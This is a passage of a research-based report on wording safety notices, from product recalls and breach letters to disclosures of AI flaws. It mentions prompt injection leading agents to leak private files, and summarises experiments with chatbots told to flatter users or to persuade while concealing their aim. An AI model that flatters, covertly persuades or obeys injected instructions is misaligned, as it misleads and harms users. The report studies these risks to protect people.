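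The evidence on wording is much weaker. The main report discusses only statistically significant results from the experiment, and its chapter on content and layout contains none. The consultants write that support for banning soothing terms came mainly from earlier literature, focus groups and interviews. The evidence on effort is also limited. According to a footnote, the samples were too small to detect significant effects, although the results suggested that extra effort reduced compliance.

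The focus groups show why companies should name the harm. When told that a coffee machine might overheat, a German participant thought it "might get a little warm", and a Portuguese participant would have made one or two more coffees before returning it. When the notice mentioned an electric shock, people said they would stop using the machine at once. "Overheating" described the fault accurately, but readers had to work out the consequence, and some of them got it wrong. An AI developer could make the same mistake by writing that an agent "may follow unintended instructions" when the danger is that it will send the user's private files to a stranger.

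Stronger design did not always help. Some participants found a red frame and warning signs eye-catching, but others thought they made an email look like spam. One participant thought the appeal to "protect yourself and your loved ones" was excessive.

Soothing language was common in recall notices before the ban. The consultants found it in 35 of the 55 notices they examined. Labels such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" appeared in 27, references to rare cases or specific conditions in 20, and statements that there had been no injuries in two. The sample is unlikely to be representative because the researchers were looking for examples of best practice, according to the technical annex to the European Commission study.

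The experiment suggests that telling people about a fault need not destroy their trust, though companies might fear that a blunt notice will drive customers away. Of the people who clicked on the first alert, 68% afterwards called the manufacturer trustworthy or very trustworthy, and 62% said they would probably buy from it again. These figures are probably too high, because people who distrusted the company may not have clicked.

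### From receiving a notice to acting on it

A 2003 review for the US government divided the response to a recall into five steps, which the British researchers also use. Owners have to receive the notice and recognise that it concerns them, understand it, remember the instructions, weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and act, with some people dropping out at every step.

Recalls lose owners at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of owners receive a notice, 80% of those understand it, 80% of those remember what to do, 60% of those decide it is worth doing and 60% of those do it. About 14% of owners would then have acted. Better wording that raised understanding from 80% to 90% would bring the total to about 16%, while getting the original notice to every owner would bring it to about 23%.

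**Reach.** In the consumer survey that accompanied the EU experiment, 42% of respondents remembered seeing any recall information in the previous two years. Older people, people in financial difficulty and people who used the internet less were less likely to have seen any. In the US in 2017, the correction rate (the share of products for which owners took up the remedy) was 50% when companies could contact at least 95% of owners directly, and 6% when they relied on press releases. Direct contact probably explains only part of this gap, because companies tend to have contact details for buyers of expensive products, which owners have more reason to return anyway.

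BEIS cites research showing that people tend to read only the first sentence of a warning label and best remember the beginning and end of a sequence. A notice should therefore start with the danger and what to do about it. The British experiment can't show how much people forget, because it showed them the message again before asking questions about it.

The EU survey asked 153 people why they had ignored a recall of something they owned. A quarter said the product was cheap, 21% said the process took too much time or effort, and 20% said there was no risk in continuing to use the product. Among 368 people who said they would ignore a hypothetical recall, the most common reason was the belief that there was no risk, at 27%. Reassuring wording could do harm by giving people who would rather do nothing a reason not to act.

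The remedy a company offers also affects response. Raithel, Hock and Mafael (2023), in *Product recall effectiveness and consumers’ participation in corrective actions*, combined data on past American recalls with two experiments. They found that response improved by 11.4% on average when a company offered a full remedy, such as a replacement, instead of a partial one, such as a do-it-yourself repair kit.

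People who mean to respond to a recall often don't. The table compares what people say about themselves with what they did in the experiment and what happened in real recalls.

| Group | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK panel members who remembered a recall of a large appliance | Said they complied | 95% |
| EU survey respondents who remembered a recall of their own product | Said they contacted the company or disposed of the product | 63% |
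| EU experiment, direct message | Clicked, then acted on the notice | About 18% |
| EU experiment, general banner | Clicked, then acted on the notice | About 5% |
| Recalls in general, as BEIS reports them | Actual response | 10–20% |
| US recalls with direct contact | Actual correction rate | 50% |
| US recalls announced by press release | Actual correction rate | 6% |

The 95% comes from people who remembered a recall and had volunteered for a survey panel, so they were unusually attentive. Owners who never heard about a recall can't report having ignored it. The gap is still wide enough to make stated intentions a poor guide to how many people a notice will protect. In the EU survey, another 24% of those who remembered a recall of their own product admitted they had kept using it "with extra caution".

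The summary of the European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to maximise the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) estimates that injuries from recalled products still in people's homes cost society about €378 million in 2019. Contacting owners directly instead of advertising the recalls could have saved €73 million of that.

### Notices about data breaches

A data breach notice resembles a warning about an AI flaw more than a heater recall does, because the recipient has nothing to send back and often can't tell whether the problem has affected them. Yixin Zou and colleagues analysed 161 breach notices in *You "Might" Be Affected* (2019). The notices were long and required advanced reading skills, and many played down or obscured the recipient's likelihood of being affected. Companies often described protective steps in long paragraphs and gave little guidance on which to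 take first.

Another study by Zou and colleagues, *"I've Got Nothing to Lose"* (2018), interviewed 24 people about the breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau. Many knew about the breach and worried about it, but few knew whether it had affected them, and even fewer had protected themselves. They found the protective steps too expensive or inconvenient, thought they were unlikely to be victims, or tended to wait until harm had occurred. Neither study tested whether clearer wording would have changed what people did, but the interviews suggest that wording alone would not have been enough, because even people who knew about the risk often did nothing.

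The phrase "your data may have been affected" is hard to act on because it can describe different situations. The company may know that thieves took some customers' records but not whose. Or it may know that they took this customer's record but not whether anyone has used it. In the second case, "may" makes a known theft sound like a possibility. A better notice would state what the company knows and what it doesn't: "The stolen file included your address and bank details. We do not know whether anyone has used them."

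American car recall letters already make a similar separation between what the manufacturer knows and what it doesn't. They state that a defect exists in a particular group of vehicles and that the notice applies to the owner's vehicle. The manufacturer can then add that some vehicles in the group may not have the defect.

### Leaving out facts that are true but calming

Some of the expressions that EU law bans can be accurate, and leaving out an accurate fact can also mislead people. The EU regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, yet its rules on notices discourage companies from mentioning that the probability is low. To estimate the cost of failed recalls, the EU study assumed that a recalled product left with its owner has between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of causing an injury over its lifetime, and "in rare situations" would fairly describe much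 of that range.

Critics can also argue that the ban replaces false reassurance with needless alarm. Readers have limited time, and if notices for a one-in-100 danger and a one-in-10,000 danger look the same, people can't tell which to deal with first. They may also start to ignore recall notices if most of the products they read about never seem to hurt anyone.

Supporters of the ban can reasonably reply that knowing the probability of harm would not change the decision in an ordinary recall. If the company offers a free replacement, an owner should stop using a faulty heater whether the chance of a shock is one in 100 or one in 10,000. The same is true of the contaminated eggs in the FDA guide.

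The banned phrases are also vague. A reader can't tell whether "rare" means one in 100 or one in a million, and the company choosing the word has an interest in sounding safe. The absence of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the product may be new or its owners may not have reported what happened. The absence of known misuse is weak evidence for much the same reasons.

Standard American recall announcements state how many incidents have occurred, so there is some direct evidence on accident reports. Raithel and colleagues found that a higher likelihood of incidents increased the response only when the company had a good reputation. They suggest that customers of a respected company treat a recall without incidents as an exception and feel less need to act. This gives the ban modest support, especially for well-regarded companies. But the study compares different recalls,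 so it can't show how deleting the sentence about accidents from a given notice would change the response.

Of the banned expressions, "voluntary" can be cut without loss to owners because it describes how the company came to issue the recall without describing the danger. "In rare situations" contains some information about the danger but is vague. A company can instead give a figure and the conditions under which it applies.

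The supporters' reply also holds only if there is one right action and a complete remedy. A residual vulnerability in an AI agent usually has neither, so people deciding whether to let an agent read their email need to know how large the danger is.

The ban on "in specific situations" would be especially harmful here, because a statement like "This attack works only when the assistant reads web pages or messages from strangers" tells people what to avoid, even though it also makes the flaw sound less alarming. The American approach suits such flaws better. A developer would have to state plainly that the flaw exists and could not imply that the user's product is free of it, but could then explain what limits the risk.

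### What carries over to AI models

None of these experiments tested notices about AI, so applying them to model flaws takes judgement. The finding about direct contact probably transfers best. A developer whose users sign in can show each of them a message inside the product and may be able to tell them whether they used the affected feature, whereas a heater manufacturer often doesn't know who its customers are. Bullet points and a plain description of the harm should also help, since they make any text easier to follow.

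Direct contact fails when people use a model through another company's app. American car rules address a similar problem by requiring a leasing company that receives a recall letter to forward it within ten days to the person leasing the car, unless the manufacturer has written to that person directly. An AI developer could write a similar duty into its contracts with businesses that build on its models. Forwarded notices would still not reach people who never use the model but whose data or job applications pass through it.

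The interim notice can also be adapted to AI vulnerabilities. Under the American rule, a second letter announces the remedy when it arrives, but prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. A developer could instead write again whenever a mitigation or a new attack changes what users should do. Each message would need to make clear that the earlier warning still applies in part, or readers may think an improvement has solved the problem.

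Later notices should also refer to the earlier ones. When Canada's health ministry reviewed its own recall website, it found separate, unlinked recalls for the same problem. It also found that many notices about phones read like press releases and did not make clear what people should do. AI developers could easily publish unlinked notices too, because one flaw can affect several models and products, each with its own announcement.

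Other parts of the recall model fit AI vulnerabilities badly. "Product safety recall" would be a misleading headline when nobody has to return anything. Telling everyone to stop using an assistant would be excessive for many flaws. The EU template's allowance for temporary safe use is a better pattern. A developer could tell people to disconnect the assistant from their email until a specific fix arrives, and explain that they can keep using it for other tasks.

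The biggest difference from product recalls is that AI developers can install a fix without their users' help, as OpenAI did with its browser agent. They can replace every copy of a model they host even if users never learn about the flaw. A carmaker needs owners to read the letter and bring in the car, so the correction rate shows roughly how well the recall worked.

Users may still need to act after such a fix. If an attacker could have made an agent forward private messages last month, today's update won't recover any that were sent. Users may need to look through their sent mail, change passwords or warn someone else. They have little reason to do so if they hear only that the developer has fixed the flaw, and none if they hear nothing, so past damage can go undiscovered even when the update works perfectly.

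Managing the remaining risk also takes repeated effort. A car owner visits the garage once, but someone using an agent may have to read a confirmation request every time the agent is about to send money or share a file. BEIS cites research in which even a minor inconvenience made people much less likely to follow safety messages. People will probably be less likely to take precautions every day than to make a single trip to the garage.

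The most useful recommendation in the European Commission study may be to offer default options that consumers can opt out of, which has little to do with wording. People short of time then don't have to make a decision. An AI developer could switch off an agent's access to email while a serious flaw remains, and let users who accept the risk switch it back on. The notice would need to explain the change and the danger to those users, but people who never read it would already have the safer setting.

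## Whether describing flaws gives users the right level of trust

A warning about a faulty heater works if owners stop using the heater, but most people who read about a flaw in an AI assistant will go on using it, and many of them should. They can make the mistake of still relying on the assistant where it is unsafe, or of no longer relying on it where it would have helped. A notice that simply lowers trust may reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

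### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from reliance, which is behavior. Someone can say in a survey that they distrust chatbots and then copy a chatbot's answer into a tax form. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which belongs to the user, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system and depends on the task. Trust is well calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, so a fall in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too much for the task.

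The equivalent standard for behaviour is appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, describes it as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Counting how often people change their answers to match the AI's can't measure this, because the count doesn't show whether the AI's answers were correct.

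Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used a measure that covers both errors. People answer a question, read the AI's advice and answer again. The researchers drop cases in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, since these reveal nothing about reliance, and calculate two rates from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance = right advice followed / (right advice followed + right advice rejected)
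- Relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected / (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice followed)

Low relative AI reliance means people reject good advice (under-reliance), and low relative self-reliance means they follow bad advice (over-reliance). Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. Bo and colleagues also divide the share of right advice people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. A ratio of 1 means people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong.

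The table shows, with invented figures, how a warning can reduce one error and increase the other.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed, per 100 wrong answers | 60 | 40 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 right answers | 20 | 40 |
| Total errors in 200 answers, half of them right | 80 | 80 |
| Total errors in 1,000 answers, 900 of them right | 240 | 400 |

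After the warning, the people in this example are warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They follow right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, both before and after the warning, but the ratio of the two rates rises from 1.33 to 1.5. The ratio can therefore make a warning look better than it is, so both rates need to appear alongside it.

Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right and how harmful each kind of error is. When 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the warning stops users from following 20 wrong answers but leads them to reject 180 more right ones. It does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of drug doses but probably isn't of recipes.

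A small experiment with 36 Estonian school students produced a similar pattern. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The others read only a short general introduction. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on half of them. Students who had read the full text followed wrong advice 49% of the time, against 56% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They rejected correct advice 37% of the time, against 19%, a statistically significant difference. Counting both kinds of error, they averaged about 3.4 over the eight puzzles, compared with 3.0 for the other group.

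The sample is too small to show that the text did harm overall. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the full text in under 30 seconds, although many readers of any real notice skim it.

### Risk messages about health advice

In a larger experiment than the Estonian one, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how descriptions of AI risks affect users' trust. The researchers randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the generic line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards, each naming a risk, explaining it briefly and showing a health conversation in which the AI had responded badly. Two of these groups read about general risks of language models, and two about risks specific to health. One group in each pair also read about the mechanisms behind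 the risks, such as how a model generates text from probabilities.

Everyone looked at the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and then answered 11 questions about their trust in AI for health information. Trust averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale in the group with the generic line and 2.73 among people who had read any of the four sets of cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had seen only the generic line would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who had read the cards about 62% of the time.

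Participants who read the health-specific cards trusted AI less than those who read the general ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Every card used a health conversation as its example, so organising the message around the user's purpose seems to matter, not only the choice of example. Trust was slightly lower when the cards explained the mechanisms, but in the main test this difference could have been due to chance.

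The cards made no detectable difference to people's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health questions, which averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them. Participants' written comments suggest a reason. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One thought the tool's unreliability made it useless without "a structured way of using it".

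The effects differed by task. The researchers asked people how comfortable they would be using a language model rather than an ordinary web search for each of five purposes. The cards shifted preferences away from AI by about 0.3 standard deviations both for medical questions and for help with living with a condition or impairment. A similar shift for therapeutic support fell just short of statistical significance. Preferences barely changed for lifestyle advice or for companionship, where people preferred AI to search whether or not they had read the cards.

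The cards' effects also depended on what people already knew about AI. In the group with the generic line, participants who scored lowest on a test of AI knowledge trusted AI most and felt most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered these participants' trust most, bringing it closer to that of better-informed participants. The cards raised confidence only among people who knew more about AI, and lowered it most among those who said they didn't enjoy effortful thinking. These comparisons are exploratory, and the knowledge test had only two questions.

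Zhou and colleagues see the fall in trust as a correction because it was largest among people who understood AI least. That is plausible, but nobody measured how much trust the assistants deserved, and the better-informed participants could have been wrong too. Unchanged confidence is also hard to judge, because many of the confident people knew little and greater confidence wouldn't necessarily have been an improvement.

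The experiment has other limits. Participants saw the messages once and answered questions straight afterwards, and the experiment did not measure whether they relied on AI more wisely. The comparison group did not see the cards, so part of the effect may come from the time and attention the others gave to risk. Because every group saw the generic line, the results can't show whether that line has any effect.

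### Showing people a limitation

Describing a flaw doesn't always lower trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 British adults and an AI system that judges from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is cancerous. Each participant rated 15 of the system's predictions. For each photograph, they saw a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

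Before they started, participants received one of five briefings. One contained no example predictions, one showed confident predictions, one showed unconfident predictions, and one showed one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, and added that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

People who learned of this limitation rated their trust in individual predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people whose briefing had no examples. A later check showed that the first group had understood the message about the limitation. Disclosure did not make these users more cautious, although a developer might have expected it to.

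However, describing the limitation probably didn't cause the rise in trust. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning about altered photographs. That group's average was about 71, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing worked examples may have made people more comfortable with the system, with or without the warning.

Ventura and colleagues also measured the gap between people's trust and the system's actual performance. This gap differed between the limitation briefing and the one without examples on only some of their benchmarks. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap on average, while the briefings added about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the system was doing. But part of the 31% would arise even if nobody noticed. If people's trust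 stayed at about 70 for every set, the gap would still vary because the system does better on some sets than on others. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

Participants' trust didn't become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. This is not very surprising, because they never had to act on a prediction and faced no consequences when one was wrong. Ordinary chatbot users are often in the same position, since a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

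### Labels on flattering and persuasive chatbots

Two large experiments in 2026 tested whether labels reduce a chatbot's influence as well as users' trust in it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Participants saw no label, a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

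The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The labels needed to counteract a substantial influence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with live conversations, in which people who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to make amends.

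The labels could still have a small benefit. The margin of error for the shorter sycophancy warning allows an improvement of up to 0.19 standard deviations in how right people thought they were, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. Even so, a developer could easily mistake the fall in reported trust for protection, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

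They suggest several reasons why the warnings failed. The labels didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. People may also accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Some participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment reacted this way, including one who had no large personal concerns about the risks but worried about other users.

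A more specific disclosure worked much better against deliberate persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Without a label, the conversation moved people's views 12.6 points towards that policy on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, the shift was 13.1 points. The shift was 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its aim.

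The plain label probably failed because it contained nothing new. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. The instructions contained information that people didn't already have and could use while reading each message. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because participants received the position, the method and the concealment order together.

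The topic may also explain why this disclosure worked and the sycophancy warnings didn't. People probably find it easier to discount an argument about public policy than a comforting judgement of their own behaviour. The disclosure was also definite, while the sycophancy warnings described something the chatbot "may" do.

Halving a chatbot's influence doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement, though, and both experiments measured only whether people accepted too much of what the chatbots said. The persuasive chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so people who resisted it may have rejected some sound arguments along with the weak ones. In the sycophancy experiment, every participant talked to a flattering model, so the researchers couldn't see whether the warning would also lead people to dismiss fair support from an honest one.

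### Disclaimers and what people do with advice

Bo and colleagues measured both errors with 400 people, who answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They received a mixture of good and bad advice that GPT-4o had written in advance. One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a fixed disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information", and a third saw the words the model was least certain about highlighted in red. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

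| Version of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer had lower rates of both errors, and only it raised the ratio by more than chance would readily explain. Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the final answer prevented more over-reliance than the disclaimer did. People in those groups also seemed to reject more good advice, but the increases were not statistically significant.

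This is encouraging but not strong evidence for simple disclaimers. On the bean task, none of the three versions significantly improved the ratio. People also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which encourages them to think. Someone who asks a chatbot first and then reads the disclaimer might behave differently. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after they made the right one, so confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided correctly.

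In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) also found that a warning about possible inaccuracies made people better at detecting invented facts without significantly lowering their belief in genuine answers. The 419 participants rated the accuracy of answers that were genuine or contained minor or major inventions. They only rated short texts, so the study doesn't show what people would do with the answers.

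Asking people to be generally sceptical has worked less well. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with AI advice that became worse partway through. Some were told to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice. According to a summary from the research centre TRR 318, this did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Peters and Scharlau used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to choose one answer over the other. A call for scepticism can easily change people's readiness to accept advice without giving them a new way to spot bad advice.

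A warning can also have a delayed benefit. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their share of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. While the AI was advising, people made errors on those images 32% of the time if they had been warned about AI error and 35% if they hadn't. After the help stopped, the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it. People who had never had AI help made errors on 6% of those images. The warning did little to stop people from following bad advice, but it seems to have made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked alone.

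### Labels that reassure, and warnings that fade

Some labels are designed to raise trust. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which labels describing an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in it and their intention to use it. In another study they cite, certification raised people's trust before they had tried the system and made them less vigilant. A badge showing that an independent tester has checked an agent for prompt injection could have the same effect, even if the notice beside it accurately described the remaining vulnerability.

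The model proposed by Steinmetz and colleagues has a similar weakness. It scores a system from level 1 to level 4 in areas such as performance and security. A high performance score means the developer understands well how the system performs, not that it performs well. A hurried reader could easily mistake "level 4" for a mark of quality. The proposal includes no test of how users interpret the scores.

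Even a disclaimer that admits weakness might reassure some people. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found that some took a disclaimer on AI content as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits, and one said it had increased their confidence. The study was only exploratory, and it found no significant effect from where the disclaimer appeared. Asking users whether a warning affected them is a poor way to find out, since people in the study who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw one at the top of the page.

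The effects of seeing the same warning every day are largely unknown. Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the same of their disclosure, but neither experiment tested this. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their banner on screen throughout, but only for a single conversation. A company can't assume that a message with a modest effect on first reading will still have that effect a year later, especially if it appears below every answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

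### What helps people tell safe uses from unsafe ones

An Australian trial provides the clearest evidence that a message can make people cautious when caution is warranted. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, studied 592 adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Two groups learned which kinds of health question are riskier to ask ChatGPT, one from a short animation and the other from a set of images. A control group saw neither.

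| Group | Intention to ask riskier questions (out of 5) | Intention to ask safer questions (out of 5) | Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.12 | 3.89 | 3.17 |
| Images | 2.69 | 3.90 | 2.84 |
| Animation | 2.42 | 3.94 | 2.58 |

People became less willing to ask ChatGPT the riskier questions, such as how to interpret a blood test result or whether symptoms called for a doctor. They stayed just as willing to ask the safer ones, such as what a blood test measures, although their overall trust in ChatGPT fell. A survey that measured only trust could not have distinguished this result from general wariness.

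The trial measured intentions immediately after the lesson, with questions that closely matched what the lesson had taught. People may act differently when they are worried about a real test result. Which questions are safe and which are risky also changes as models improve. The researchers settled their main messages by May 2024, so anyone writing a notice now would need to check those messages against current models.

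Naming specific uses gives people a rule they can apply without judging an answer's quality. This helps greatly when they lack the knowledge to check the answer, as most patients do. The health-specific cards in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were closer to this than the general ones, but they described what could go wrong without identifying which questions to ask and which to avoid. This may be why they lowered trust without making people more confident about what to do.

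Practice with feedback may help when people can check the answers themselves. Clerc and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour lesson, part of it practical, with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who took it solved more science problems correctly with an AI assistant than those who didn't. They were also better at evaluating good answers and more likely to ask a follow-up question when they needed one. How much pupils said they knew about AI did not predict how well they did. A developer can't fit a two-hour lesson into a notice, but could show one real failure next to a sound answer and point out the difference.

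Other common elements of these messages seem mainly to make people warier or to have no effect. Telling users that a chatbot is AI had no effect in either of the large labelling experiments, and explaining how language models work has not clearly helped people rely on them appropriately. General appeals to be sceptical don't help people identify which answers to doubt. A message is more likely to work if it contains something the reader didn't know, applies to a recognisable situation and gives a step to take. This is a judgement based on studies that differ in many other ways, because no experiment has yet compared these features directly while measuring both errors.

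### Security flaws

Most of this research is about errors in answers, and some is about flattery or persuasion. There is much less evidence on how people respond to descriptions of security flaws. None of these experiments tested how people use an agent after being told about prompt injection. The closest equivalent is the limitation in the skin cancer study, because someone could alter a photograph on purpose to change the result, but participants faced no attacker.

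The findings will probably transfer imperfectly. A careful user can sometimes catch a wrong answer by working through the problem or looking up the source, but usually can't see a prompt injection, so advice to check the answer does little to help against one. Users can make good choices earlier, when they decide which accounts to connect and whether to let the agent read messages from strangers.

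Users can still make the same two errors, approving an action that an attacker planted or refusing one they wanted. Attacks are much rarer than wrong answers, so users who are wary of attacks lose more useful help for each harm they avoid. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent asks for permission 10,000 times and one request comes from an attack. If nervous users refuse an extra 1% of legitimate requests, they will block about 100 useful actions and stop at most one attack. That could be worthwhile if the attack would have emptied a bank account. For minor actions, the extra refusals would probably teach people to approve everything without reading.

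## What it costs when reassurance proves wrong

The experiments with AI users mostly measured trust within minutes of a message. A reassuring notice can do well on that measure and still prove wrong months later, when a researcher publishes a working attack or the developer finds misuse it had missed earlier. To measure the damage, researchers have to give people a hopeful message and then tell them it was wrong. The best examples of such studies concern COVID-19 vaccines.

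### Vaccine messages that turned out too hopeful

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from November 2020, before most people had heard how well the Covid-19 vaccines worked. In it, 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine. In the confident version, the vaccine was 60% effective, there was "a very good chance" it would work for the listener, and the government would be able to lift restrictions. In the cautious version, the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, the data did not allow a more precise figure, and the government might be able to lift restrictions. All the participants then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

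Before the bad news, both groups trusted the representative equally, so the confident version had earned no more trust than the cautious one. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had read the confident version, leaving them 0.34 standard deviations below the others. A randomly chosen reader of the cautious version would report more trust than a randomly chosen reader of the confident version about 60% of the time. Willingness to get the vaccine also fell more after the confident version.

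The 40% figure was outside the cautious version's range, so that version was wrong too, though by less. Unlike the confident version, it gave a range and a reason for the doubt, and it made softer promises. The experiment can't show which of these differences protected trust.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (2024), Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns isolated the effect of stating a range. They surveyed 2,165 people in the UK in December 2020. Some read that a vaccine was 90% effective, and others also read that the true figure very likely lay between 83% and 97%. Another group read the range with an explanation of why nobody could be exact. Later in the survey, those in these groups who received an update read that the vaccine had turned out to be 83% effective, the bottom of the range. Other participants instead read an estimate that 2 in 10,000 people would have serious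 side effects, with or without a range of 1 to 6, and an update that put the figure at 6.

Stating the range did not immediately lower people's willingness to get the vaccine. The only clear drawback was that people who read the safety range with its explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen either form of the range were more willing to get the vaccine than people who had seen only the 90%. The result for safety was similar but fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment shows that a range can protect people's willingness to act, but not whether it protects the speaker's reputation, because Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the manufacturer.

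*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) tested the closest match to a safety assurance. Its 800 participants read a made-up statement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no doubt, and another expressed doubt without giving a reason. The other two attributed the doubt to the small number vaccinated so far or to incomplete records of what had happened to patients. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust if it had expressed doubt at the start, and giving a reason did no apparent harm.

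A company that announces "no evidence of misuse" and later finds some would be in much the same position as the authority in this study. But the study's participants were mostly young, educated and used to the internet, and Charlotte Dries called the setup "very artificial" in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

| Experiment | First message | Later news | Effect of stating doubt at the start |
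|---|---|---|---|
| Batteux and colleagues | 60% effective, or 50–70% | About 40% | Smaller loss of trust and of willingness to get the vaccine |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues, effectiveness | 90% effective, with or without a range of 83–97% | 83% | More willingness to get the vaccine |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues, safety | Serious side effects in 2 in 10,000, with or without a range of 1–6 | 6 in 10,000 | Slightly more willingness, but possibly due to chance |
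| Dries and colleagues | No link to heart inflammation, with or without doubt | A link | Smaller loss of trust |

Admitting doubt probably reduces the loss of trust when bad news follows, since three teams found this with different wording and different kinds of bad news. The reason is less clear, but one explanation is that doubt makes the bad news less surprising. Of the people who had seen only the 90% figure, 84% said the vaccine was less effective than they had expected, compared with 61% of those who had also seen the range. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues the bad news fell outside the range and the cautious speaker still kept more trust. People may also have given that speaker some credit for candour.

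The effect was weaker for safety. Serious side effects had tripled from 2 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of people who had seen only the single figure said the update was about what they expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that the two rates seemed equally small to them. Readers of an AI notice may react the same way to attack success rates below 1%.

Batteux and colleagues review results from other fields, which are mixed. People who learned of a terrorist attack blamed intelligence forecasters less if the forecasts had included uncertainty. In geology, researchers found no difference in lost credibility between certain and uncertain forecasts after an unlikely event. In an investment study, people lost trust in forecasters who had expressed no doubt and were wrong, but they did not withdraw their money. Similarly, users might keep using an AI assistant after a false reassurance but stop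 believing the company's safety notices, and the company would not see that loss of trust in its usage figures.

### Why stating doubt doesn't change trust on average

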